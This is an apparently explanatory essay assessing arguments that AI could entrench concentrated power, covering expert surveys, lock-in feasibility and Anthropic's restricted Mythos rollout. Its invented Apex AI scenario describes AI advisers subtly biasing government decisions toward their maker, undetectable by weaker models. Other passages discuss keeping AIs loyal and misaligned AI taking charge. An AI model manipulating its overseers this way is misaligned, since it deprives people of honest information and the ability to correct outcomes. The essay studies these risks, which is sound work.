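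The third way is epistemic interference, which means damaging people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Companies might keep their progress secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, even if nobody intended this. A company could run a separate lobbying campaign for every member of Congress, offering money and superhuman help with re-election. Hadshar doubts that interference would be enough by itself, and calls it the least studied of the three.

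Premise 4 relies heavily on this part, which is the least studied. Most powerful people would lose if somebody else gained a monopoly on power, so they have a strong reason to join forces to prevent it. The argument needs an explanation for why they don't. Ignorance is one of the few explanations that would apply to generals, billionaires and voters alike.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from a world in which nobody dominates. A threat model is an account of the steps by which a technology could lead to a given harm, and a polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of its parts, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe. Bales doesn't argue that this is likely, and compares the exercise to NASA's planning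 for a space mission, which covers any failure plausible enough to be worth exploring.

The harms interact because each one reduces society's ability to deal with the others. Suppose a health service has 100 spare staff, and a cyberattack and an epidemic would each need 70. It could cope with either alone, but if both happened in the same month, it would be 40 staff short. Bales cites the British response to COVID-19 as a real case in which one crisis left little capacity for anything else. Unemployment and inequality could also cause unrest that weakens the state, while disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

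Bales thinks this could end in catastrophe in three ways: extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control, or a takeover by AI systems. In the first case, a weakened society might, for instance, fail to enforce its laws against monopolies, so those with the best AI would gain more and more power.

| Premise | Hendrycks and colleagues | 80,000 Hours | Bales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable AI | Expect rapid progress | Survey of researchers, automated AI research | Assumes it |
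| 2. Narrow control | Few own the data centres and data | One developer pulls ahead, AI replaces staff | Benefits go to a few people, firms and countries |
| 3. Political power | Surveillance, persuasion, weapons | Power grabs, wealth, epistemic interference | Autonomous armies, surveillance |
| 4. Failed checks | Rulers need fewer officials, companies drown out citizens | People can't see what is happening or coordinate | Other crises exhaust society first |
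| 5. Severe outcome | Totalitarian rule, no more moral progress | Tyranny, or a far worse future than was possible | Widespread suffering, or a lost chance to flourish |
| 6. Hard to reverse | AI outlasts the dictator | Strikes and uprisings lose their force | The powerful use their power to keep it |

Bales's version changes the order of events, so that the checks weaken first and power concentrates afterwards. Bales assumes that power is widely spread today, so the argument isn't weakened if that is true.

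But it also creates a puzzle, because the state has to be too weak to stop a monopoly and later strong enough to run a totalitarian regime. Bales suggests in a footnote that the weak and strong states might be different countries, or that a state's weakness might let plotters seize it and then rebuild it. Either could happen, but each adds a step to an already long argument. Bales also deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as by improving defences against hackers. The paper can therefore show that the catastrophe makes sense as a possibility, but it can show little about how likely it is.

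### The Apex AI story

Hadshar illustrates the argument with an invented company called Apex AI. In 2029 its AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists, and progress accelerates. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and also supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

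By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. Apex plans to merge with another company, Paradox AI, and together they would have 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The president proposes to block the merger. The proposal fails after the council's economic models forecast that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse. All of the council's AI systems run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, in ways that less advanced models can't detect. Citizens' own AI advisers, which mostly come from Apex or Paradox, tell them that the merger is good for the country.

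By 2035 the American economy has tripled. The two companies' executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to because their companies' AI systems write most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, and their security rules determine what the other members can see.

This is the invented benefits ministry on a much larger scale. In both cases, software drafts the options and chooses what the person in charge reads. The minister never heard an objection, but the president has one and raises it. The economic forecast outweighs it by making action look ruinous. Apex has the easier task because the merger goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so the forecast only has to make the president hesitate.

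Hadshar never says whether the forecast was wrong. A model biased towards Apex might still be right about China. The bias would then be very hard to prove, because a president who asked for examples of the model's past mistakes might not get any.

The story also takes several things for granted. Apex's rivals start only months behind, but they never produce a model good enough to expose the bias. The American firms that own the other 40% of the computing power would suffer from the merger, and any of them, or the Treasury, could pay for a second forecast. Apex has only three of the nine votes, so it needs at least two officials or other executives to trust its advice every time. The story also leaves out the three congressional elections and the presidential election that the United States would hold between 2029 and 2035, during a period of rising unemployment.

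Another large assumption concerns money. The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year. To provide half of that at the current corporate tax rate of 21%, AI companies would need annual profits of around $12 trillion, roughly two-fifths of today's American GDP, and they would have three years to get there. Congress could raise the rate or tax AI another way, but it would have to act against the wishes of the country's most powerful companies.

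The story is still useful. It shows how a company could keep its position without a coup, a forged document or an obviously false claim, and where an independent economic model would have helped. But it stops before the catastrophe. Nobody in it starves or goes to prison, and the country is three times as rich, so Hadshar has to argue separately that such an arrangement would turn out badly.

### What 272 experts estimated

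In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

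For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 was 18% without new measures (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with them. The average severity rating was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest of the 24 risks but only 0.02 below the top three. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to the 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks.

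The 18% covers much more than the chance of an AI dictatorship. The full category was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and catastrophic harm could mean global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in, more than a million deaths, or a loss of over $100 billion. One expert, commenting on the separate category of unemployment, pointed out that a million software engineers who each lost a $100,000 salary for a year would reach that figure, even if society was otherwise flourishing. Another, who was rating power centralisation, described large companies squeezing AI start-ups until their investors lost billions, which would not end self-government.

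The experts also gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with practical measures in place. This suggests that the bar for catastrophe was low, or that people are reluctant to assign very few percentage points to any outcome. In forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

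Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The experts specialised in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. They rated only subjects they said they knew, so at most 80 people rated power centralisation. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of existential risk from AI more generally, calling them speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

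That criticism is fair for the 18%, but comparisons within the study may be more reliable because the experts used the same scale throughout. With practical measures in place, the estimate for power centralisation fell by about two-fifths, while the estimate for risks from competitive races between developers fell by more than half. One expert explained that the companies building AI are also best placed to collect its benefits, which helps them build more. The survey is therefore some evidence that specialists expect this problem to be hard to fix with ordinary remedies. It provides little evidence about premise 6, since a five-year forecast can't show that anything is permanent.

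### What each kind of argument can establish

Writers on this subject use several kinds of argument, often within a few paragraphs of each other.

| Kind of argument | Example | What it can establish | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | The four groups of risk in Hendrycks and colleagues | Which dangers to consider | It gives no idea of how likely they are |
| Fictional scenario | Apex AI | The steps can fit together | Unstated assumptions may do the work |
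| Historical analogy | The Khmer Rouge | Something similar has happened | AI may change the parts that matter |
| Removal of a check | Rulers who no longer need soldiers | A known restraint would weaken | Other restraints may remain |
| Simulation | The officer patrolling two districts | A mechanism works under stated conditions | The conditions may not hold |
| Expert survey | The Delphi study | What informed people believe | They may share the same mistake |

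Historical analogies often support one premise while weakening another. Hadshar cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, to show what a small group with unchecked power can do. This is strong evidence for premise 5, but the Khmer Rouge lost power in less than four years because Vietnam invaded. Hadshar answers that a regime controlling the whole world would have no foreign enemies. That may be true, but no such regime has ever existed, so the analogy can't support the premise that entrenched power would last, which is the one that most needs evidence.

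Arguments that AI would remove a check on power start from firmer evidence. Strikes and disobedient soldiers have restrained governments, and researchers can study what happened where those restraints were weak. But governments face many restraints at once, so showing that one would disappear doesn't show that the others would.

None of the three main texts simulates the whole route from capable AI to catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so usefully. Simulations have worked better on single steps, such as how patrol records reinforce themselves or how a population and an AI grow confident in the same mistake.

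Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although its scenario could happen only if the first group's did. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by providing a reason for it.

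The secret council, the merger and the nervous president also make the Apex story easier to picture, but each makes events less likely to follow that course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that accounts of future catastrophe can become more detailed than the evidence warrants and recommends finding separate evidence for every step.

The improbability of this story doesn't show that the danger is tiny, because Hadshar presents it as one of many possible illustrations. If there were ten independent routes to the same outcome, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. The routes here are far from independent, because nearly all of them need very capable AI. If there is only a 50% chance of such AI, and each route has an independent 3% chance once it exists, the total drops to about 13%. Critics who multiply the steps of one route and supporters who add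 up many routes can both mislead, and neither side has good estimates of the probabilities.

### Whether capability becomes power

The most developed objection to the early premises comes from people who expect AI to be very capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how quickly models improve. They use the term technological determinism for the opposing view that superintelligence will overcome all such obstacles and transform society.

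Medicine illustrates the obstacles. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They argue that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls somebody in Silicon Valley predicting in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers within 18 months. Narayanan again expects the large effects to take decades.

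This is a serious problem for the Apex story, in which three years pass between automating AI research and replacing most of the federal tax base. If the change took 30 years, Americans would elect a president seven or eight times, and regulators would have time to learn from their mistakes.

This objection is weaker against slow entrenchment. An incumbent has the same 30 years and starts with a police force, a budget and contracts, so it faces fewer obstacles than a newcomer. Some organisations also adopt AI quickly when their leaders want it badly enough. Chinese police, for example, bought more facial recognition within three months of local unrest. Hospitals adopt AI slowly partly because patients and courts can punish them for errors, and a secret police force has much less to fear from either. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept some of this, since they think institutions need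 serious reform and want a much more resilient society.

### Whether power stays distributed

Hadshar also gives reasons to doubt premise 2. Automating AI research might speed up progress only a little, so that nobody gets far ahead. If developers rely less on expensive training and more on giving models extra time to work through a problem, more companies could afford to compete. People who hold power today will also defend it against newcomers. A would-be dictator might hesitate to attempt a coup with AI systems that could act against their owner.

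The doubters are right that nobody has a monopoly on leading models. Use of these models is spread about as widely as if nine companies had equal shares. But advanced chips depend on far fewer suppliers, and a government with authority over those suppliers might control access to AI without owning any models.

Nine companies can also be a small number from the public's point of view. If they all sold to the same government and wanted the same light regulation, competition between them would do little to help.

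Premise 2 may matter less for an incumbent, since the Chinese police got results from commercial software without exclusive access to the world's best AI. Narrow control matters much more for a global catastrophe, because without it a dictatorship would still have rivals abroad with equally good AI. If many governments entrenched themselves separately, it would be terrible for their citizens, but other countries would still be free to do better.

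### Whether anyone could still correct the outcome

Even if power becomes concentrated, catastrophe follows only if people fail to correct the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets three demanding conditions for people to lose their influence permanently. They must hand over important decisions to AI, lose the practical ability to challenge those decisions, and then lose every realistic way of getting that ability back.

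The paper's description of a useful human check is a good test for premise 4. The person doing the checking needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the result. The president in the Apex story has the authority and presumably the time, but lacks independent evidence. The invented minister had no evidence at all. In both cases the easiest fix would be a second source of information that the incumbent doesn't control. Anyone who predicts permanent failure should explain why nobody would create one.

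The same paper gives a formula for keeping track of the total risk:

P(E) = p × (1 − Q) + r

Here P(E) is the chance of a permanent existential outcome, p is the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster, Q is the chance of avoiding the permanent outcome if the disaster happens, and r is the chance of reaching it without any such disaster. With invented values of 10% for p, 95% for Q and 2% for r, the total is 2.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from r. A government that prepared only for sudden disasters could therefore miss most of the risk. Entrenchment belongs mostly in r.

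Institutions sometimes correct themselves. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all developed safety rules and professional standards as people learned about the dangers. These precedents are more reassuring about accidents than about entrenchment, because an airline whose planes crash has good reason to want better rules, but an incumbent who benefits from a failed check has no reason to want it fixed. Those industries also had regulators who could act against them. Under premise 4, an entrenched incumbent would face no such regulator.

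Hadshar considers a different objection, that the outcome might not be so bad. AI could make everyone richer than today's billionaires. Rulers who felt completely secure would have no practical reason to torture dissidents, and they might even be well-meaning people who had taken power reluctantly. Hadshar finds these arguments unconvincing but worth considering. However, rulers with nothing to fear from their subjects would also have no practical reason to feed them.

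Whether entrenched power would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Hadshar and Bales would both count it as a terrible loss if everybody lived comfortably forever under a few oligarchs whom nobody could remove, when a much better future had been possible. Somebody who cares mainly about health and material comfort might accept every other premise and still refuse to call this a catastrophe. Evidence about AI can't settle that disagreement, although most people would probably want some say in whether to live under oligarchs before they knew how the oligarchs would treat them.

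### Whether the argument needs deliberate neglect

Deliberate neglect would fit under premise 4. Voters, journalists and judges can deal with only a few problems at once, so an incumbent who let one grow might keep them from noticing a transfer of power. None of the three texts makes this argument.

Bales comes closest to describing deliberate neglect in a passage on "elite inaction". Rich people can use private hospitals and live in gated communities, so they notice less of the harm that AI does and have less reason to stop it. They are indifferent to the harm, but nobody in the passage wants it to continue. Bales also discusses exhausted institutions, and exhausting them could become a strategy if, for example, a company helped to keep regulators so busy with cyberattacks that they had no time to examine its merger. This goes beyond the paper, which doesn't suggest that anyone has done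 it.

The wider argument does not need neglect, and would be much weaker if it depended on it. Suppose the checks have a 40% chance of failing for other reasons. If deliberate neglect would defeat them in a tenth of the remaining cases, the chance of failure rises to 46%. If failure instead required both neglect and those other reasons, and neglect happened a tenth of the time, the chance would fall to 4%. Neglect is therefore worth including as an additional way for checks to fail, but not as a necessary step in the argument.

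Tolerating problems because they hold the public's attention could matter more as a direct cause of disaster. A minister can shorten neglected phone queues later by hiring operators, but an incumbent who tolerated a small outbreak because it filled the news might find a few weeks later that nobody could contain it. The deaths would be permanent even if the incumbent lost office the next day, so this route to catastrophe doesn't require a monopoly on AI or a regime that lasts for centuries. Bales mentions in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't mention anyone deliberately allowing them to develop.

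The motive is the weak part of the argument. It is hard to believe that many leaders would knowingly risk a pandemic to hide a scandal, because they can catch diseases too and have easier ways to change the subject. It is more plausible that a leader would leave an outbreak alone for another week because an AI forecast had wrongly predicted that it would stay small.

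## Whether AI could make entrenched power permanent

Entrenched power is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it, and no tyranny so far has come close to being permanent. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, which is long for a totalitarian regime but spans only three leaders. *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 book chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or humanity has just been lucky.

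### Why regimes have ended

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes either lost a war or relaxed after a leader died. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Successors relaxed partly because they could see that people in freer countries were better off. In highlights of his chapter that Econlib (2005) published in advance, Caplan writes that a regime that wants to last should shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but doing so makes it fall behind its rivals.

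Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove the main causes of past instability. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

| Cause of instability | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's defeat in 1945 | A world government, or one overwhelmingly strong power |
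| Ageing and death | Stalin's successors ended the worst of the terror | AI systems that never age, or much longer human lives |
| New technology and social change | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A regime too dominant for any invention to threaten |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds in 1917 | AI that does the work of soldiers and officials |

AI doesn't by itself remove foreign rivals. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one.

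Ageing may also matter less than Caplan thinks. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But that average presumably includes many dictators who lose power in other ways, such as coups, before they die of old age, and Caplan is interested in the few regimes that survive until the founder dies.

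### Keeping a goal unchanged

A regime that wants to outlive its founders needs a precise record of what they wanted. Writing is a poor record, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could store a whole mind instead. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and later officials could ask it what the founders would have thought.

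Copying can protect such a record almost indefinitely. Suppose the founders want to preserve the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone may remove the ruler. Each stored copy has a 1% chance per year of flipping to the wrong answer. Once a year the regime compares the copies, accepts the majority answer and corrects any copy that differs.

| Copies | Chance per year that the majority is wrong | Chance of this within a million years |
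|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Virtually certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Virtually certain |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2% |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1 in 1.7 million |

The 1% figure is invented, and real computers are far more reliable. Protecting a calculation from errors also adds fairly little work. A calculation of w steps takes roughly w × log(w) steps with correction, so the extra work per step only doubles when a calculation grows from a million steps to a trillion.

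This assumes that the copies fail independently. A single flood could ruin 15 copies in one building, so the regime would have to spread them around the world. Somebody with access to all 15 could also change the answer within hours.

### Carrying it out and stopping interference

The text of the US Constitution has survived, but Americans still argue about what it means and whether officials obey it. A regime that records its goal therefore also needs staff who carry it out faithfully. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that no regime can easily ensure that its human supporters never waver, but that this would be much easier with AI supporters.

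Finnveden and colleagues describe how a regime might keep its AIs loyal. It could test each AI in simulated crises, including ones where the AI could get away with treason, and regularly reset it to a version that had passed. An AI working as an engineer needs to learn new things, so copies that had spent less time on the problem would check its designs before anyone built them. For a difficult decision, the regime could start up a fresh copy of the original AI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

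Finally, the regime has to survive disasters and enemies. An asteroid impact might block out the sun for years and starve people, but AI could run on nuclear power. Finnveden and colleagues consider whether a regime could guard against enemies by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times what the world produced. They also note that computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years, the surveillance would still cost more than the world's 2022 output at the slow rate, but only about 2% of it at the fast rate. They doubt that a regime would need to go that far, because it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming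 a rival power or escaping into space.

### What the argument leaves open

Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible but don't claim that it is likely. They accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders couldn't later change. They also don't assume that stability is bad, since the same methods could protect democratic voting or a ban on terrible weapons.

Their conclusion depends on two large assumptions: that some institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and that people learn to make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and the regime could ban anything faster but less trustworthy. They expect that if people built very capable AI without solving the problem, misaligned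 AI would end up in charge, which would be a disaster but wouldn't entrench the incumbent.

They are most confident about preserving information and resisting disruption, and less confident about keeping AI systems faithful. Lasting a million years on Earth seems easiest to them, because a regime could do it by letting nothing change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

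MacAskill argues more broadly for persistent path-dependence, the idea that an event this century could shape the distant future even if no institution stays fixed. For example, if China or the United States came to dominate the world, its government might later change completely, but the future would still differ depending on which country had won. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) uses this idea to argue that reducing existential risk should not be the overwhelming priority, because values and distributions of power could become locked in in ways that make the future better or worse without ruining it.

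Estimates of the worst case are guesses. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1%. It assumes that a dictator who had the technology and tried to rule forever would have only a 5% chance of succeeding, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

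### Whether the goals would really stay the same

In a 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues against lock-in by noting that firms, cities and nations can last for centuries, but their values change anyway. Software doesn't die, but it needs constant repair as everything around it changes. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would be kept separate from the parts of it that change through learning.

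Finnveden and colleagues share some of this doubt. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, new experience might shift its goals. Their answer is the system of resets, supervisors and votes, which should work well for an AI guard that has nothing new to learn. But an AI that runs an economy is useful because of what it has learned, and a reset would erase that.

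Voting corrects random errors, but like keeping all 15 copies in one building, it doesn't protect against something that affects every copy. If 15 copies of one AI all encounter the same persuasive argument, they may all change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime worried enough about this could keep its AI away from such arguments, or even ban philosophy.

Even an AI that never changed would have to apply old goals to new conditions. Suppose the founders decreed that every citizen has one vote, and a century later people can copy their minds into computers. The founders never said whether each copied mind gets a vote. A fresh copy of the original AI could decide, but it would know about the changes only from a briefing. Whoever wrote the briefing would have much the same influence over its decision as the software that writes the minister's weekly page has over the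 minister in the invented benefits ministry.

Finnveden and colleagues would give different briefings to several fresh copies of the AI and let them discuss what the others should read. If the copies still disagreed, the regime could choose a safe option or, in the extreme case, halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. This reply is fairly convincing for a regime that rules the world, but a regime with rivals can't safely halt progress, because it would eventually face a country with better technology.

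Storing the ruler's own mind has a different problem. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a government might not be stable. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human might come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness.

### Whether rivals would remain

Hanson finds it easy to imagine a decentralised world of competing immortals, and thinks one power would take over only if a single AI suddenly outgrew everyone else. MacAskill considers rapid growth quite likely, and in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* he gives more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will start within ten years. Such an explosion could make a small lead decisive.

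MacAskill also argues that lock-in doesn't require a single winner. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. He admits that past periods when defence had the advantage were temporary, because new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches.

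The collapse of the Soviet Union suggests that being safe from conquest isn't enough to keep a regime in power. Nuclear weapons made an invasion close to unthinkable, but according to Caplan, the example of richer countries helped to bring the regime down. Permanent borders would therefore protect a regime only if its supporters were also immune to foreign ideas, as AI supporters might be.

A lead in space, for example, could become hard to reverse. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then shut rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with hacking, jamming, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to exclude rivals but hold back from using it.

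### Neglect and long survival

Deliberately neglecting problems seems to conflict with ruling forever. Suppose a neglected problem has a 1% chance each year of getting out of hand and bringing down the government. The risk is about 4% over a four-year term, which a worried politician might well accept, but 26% over 30 years. The government's chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

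But neglect doesn't always endanger a regime. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that dictators have to follow public opinion or face overthrow. *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (Caplan, 2007) replies that Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. According to a reader quoted in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan attributes the Soviet collapse to a loss of nerve among the leaders who came after Stalin. Empty shops may have contributed by giving those leaders reasons to doubt the system. An AI successor without such doubts could stay in power much longer despite shortages.

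The danger therefore depends on what the regime neglects. A government that needs healthy workers and willing soldiers can't ignore an epidemic for long. A fully automated one could, because it wouldn't depend on either, but it couldn't ignore faults in its power stations or in the AI that guards them. It would need honest reports of those faults even if it lied to the public about everything else. The invented minister wouldn't get honest reports, because the software that kept the faulty form from parliament also kept it from the minister.

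Distraction also becomes less useful as a regime becomes more secure. The minister lets the phone queues grow because newspapers and voters can still do some damage. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have no need to distract anyone. Neglect of this kind is mainly a tool for incumbents who are still vulnerable, and it could help make their power permanent only by giving them time to become more secure.

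*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes how neglect could cause lasting damage. Governments keep moving resources to whichever problem is most visible, so the offices that plan ahead weaken. Below some threshold, rebuilding them would mean competing for money with highly efficient AI systems, and a government following its normal incentives wouldn't pay. People would then have permanently lost their influence. But the incumbent might lose too, since the government would have lost its own ability to plan. The threshold is also a strong assumption, because countries sometimes rebuild neglected institutions after a disaster.

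### A term, a generation and an indefinite future

Whether AI could make power "permanent" is easier to judge for one length of time at a time.

| Length of time | What could keep the incumbent in place | What it requires | Effect of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One electoral term | Control of the agenda, delay, distraction | AI that already exists | Can pay, because many costs arrive after the vote |
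| A generation | Surveillance, fewer human supporters, suppliers nobody can replace | Capable AI throughout the state and economy | Costs begin to reach the incumbent |
| An indefinite future | Faithful AI successors, protected records of goals, no dangerous rivals | AGI that reliably keeps its goals | Safe only for problems the regime doesn't depend on |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Researchers have observed governments timing bad news and police buying facial recognition, but nobody has observed an AI successor. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay by the founder of a group that studies lock-in, uses the term only for situations that last for centuries or longer, which excludes cases such as a safe parliamentary seat.

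Over a generation, values could also stagnate without a dictator. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models AI systems with developer-chosen values in a society whose norms would otherwise keep changing. In the model, institutions influence users, users influence the AI and the AI influences institutions, so a slowdown in one spreads to the others. The effect is worse when it reaches people with many connections. These results come only from a model, though, and Qiu and colleagues, who studied a similar loop, leave open how the loop interacts with forces that pull people's beliefs away from lock-in.

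MacAskill argues that the shorter periods could lead to the longest one. A government that secures ten years in power might use them to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. At that rate, the government would need 17 successful rounds to last a million years. If each round had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them would be about 17%. If the risk of failure started at 10% and halved every round, the chance would be about 81%. The argument therefore depends on each period in power making the next one much safer. Neglect makes the next one less safe, because a ruler who got through the first ten years by letting problems grow would start the next 20 with bigger problems.

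## Whether safety measures and warnings of catastrophe entrench incumbents

Many researchers who fear that AI will entrench governments and companies also want to keep the most dangerous AI systems away from most people. Critics object that this gives even more power to the few who keep access. Other critics object to the warnings themselves, because they think talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does and lets that harm get worse. The two objections often appear together, but either could be right without the other.

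### How Anthropic rationed Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 large partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in credits, so they could fix such flaws before attackers got similar tools.

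Outsiders had reason to take the danger seriously. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports this result but judges the danger more limited than Anthropic implied. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary.

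Anthropic then widened access in stages, with one abrupt interruption.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anyone can use Fable 5, a version with safeguards, and vetted partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody can use either model, after an order from the US government |
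| 26 June | Selected American organisations get Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, with more blocked requests |
| August | Business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 through a security product |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to an older model, but that at least 95% of sessions never involve this switch. Ordinary users therefore waited about two months for most of what the new model could do. After that, Anthropic still restricted mainly help with hacking.

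The first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which already dominate the supply of AI chips and computing power. These companies also maintain software that billions of people use, which is a reason to include them other than favouritism. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect will favour incumbents whatever the purpose, because few small organisations qualify apart from those that maintain widely used free software.

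Outsiders benefit when a partner repairs shared software such as Linux or a web browser, because everyone who installs the update gets the fix, but they benefit much less when a partner repairs its own private code. A small security firm might even lose customers to CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, two security companies among the first partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. A firm without access therefore might not know whether its competitor has it.

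The balance between safety and entrenchment depends heavily on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose a popular program has 300 serious flaws, and people with early access to the model fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week. In nine weeks, the time between the first announcement and the release of Fable 5, they would fix 184. Another 17 weeks would let them fix only 97 more, while firms without access fell further behind. On these invented numbers, most of the safety benefit comes early, while most of the entrenchment comes later. Real repairs may go more slowly, since Anthropic says that checking and patching flaws has become the bottleneck, and slower repairs would justify a longer restriction. But Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it could not have kept attackers away from such tools for much longer than that.

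### The case for a research commons

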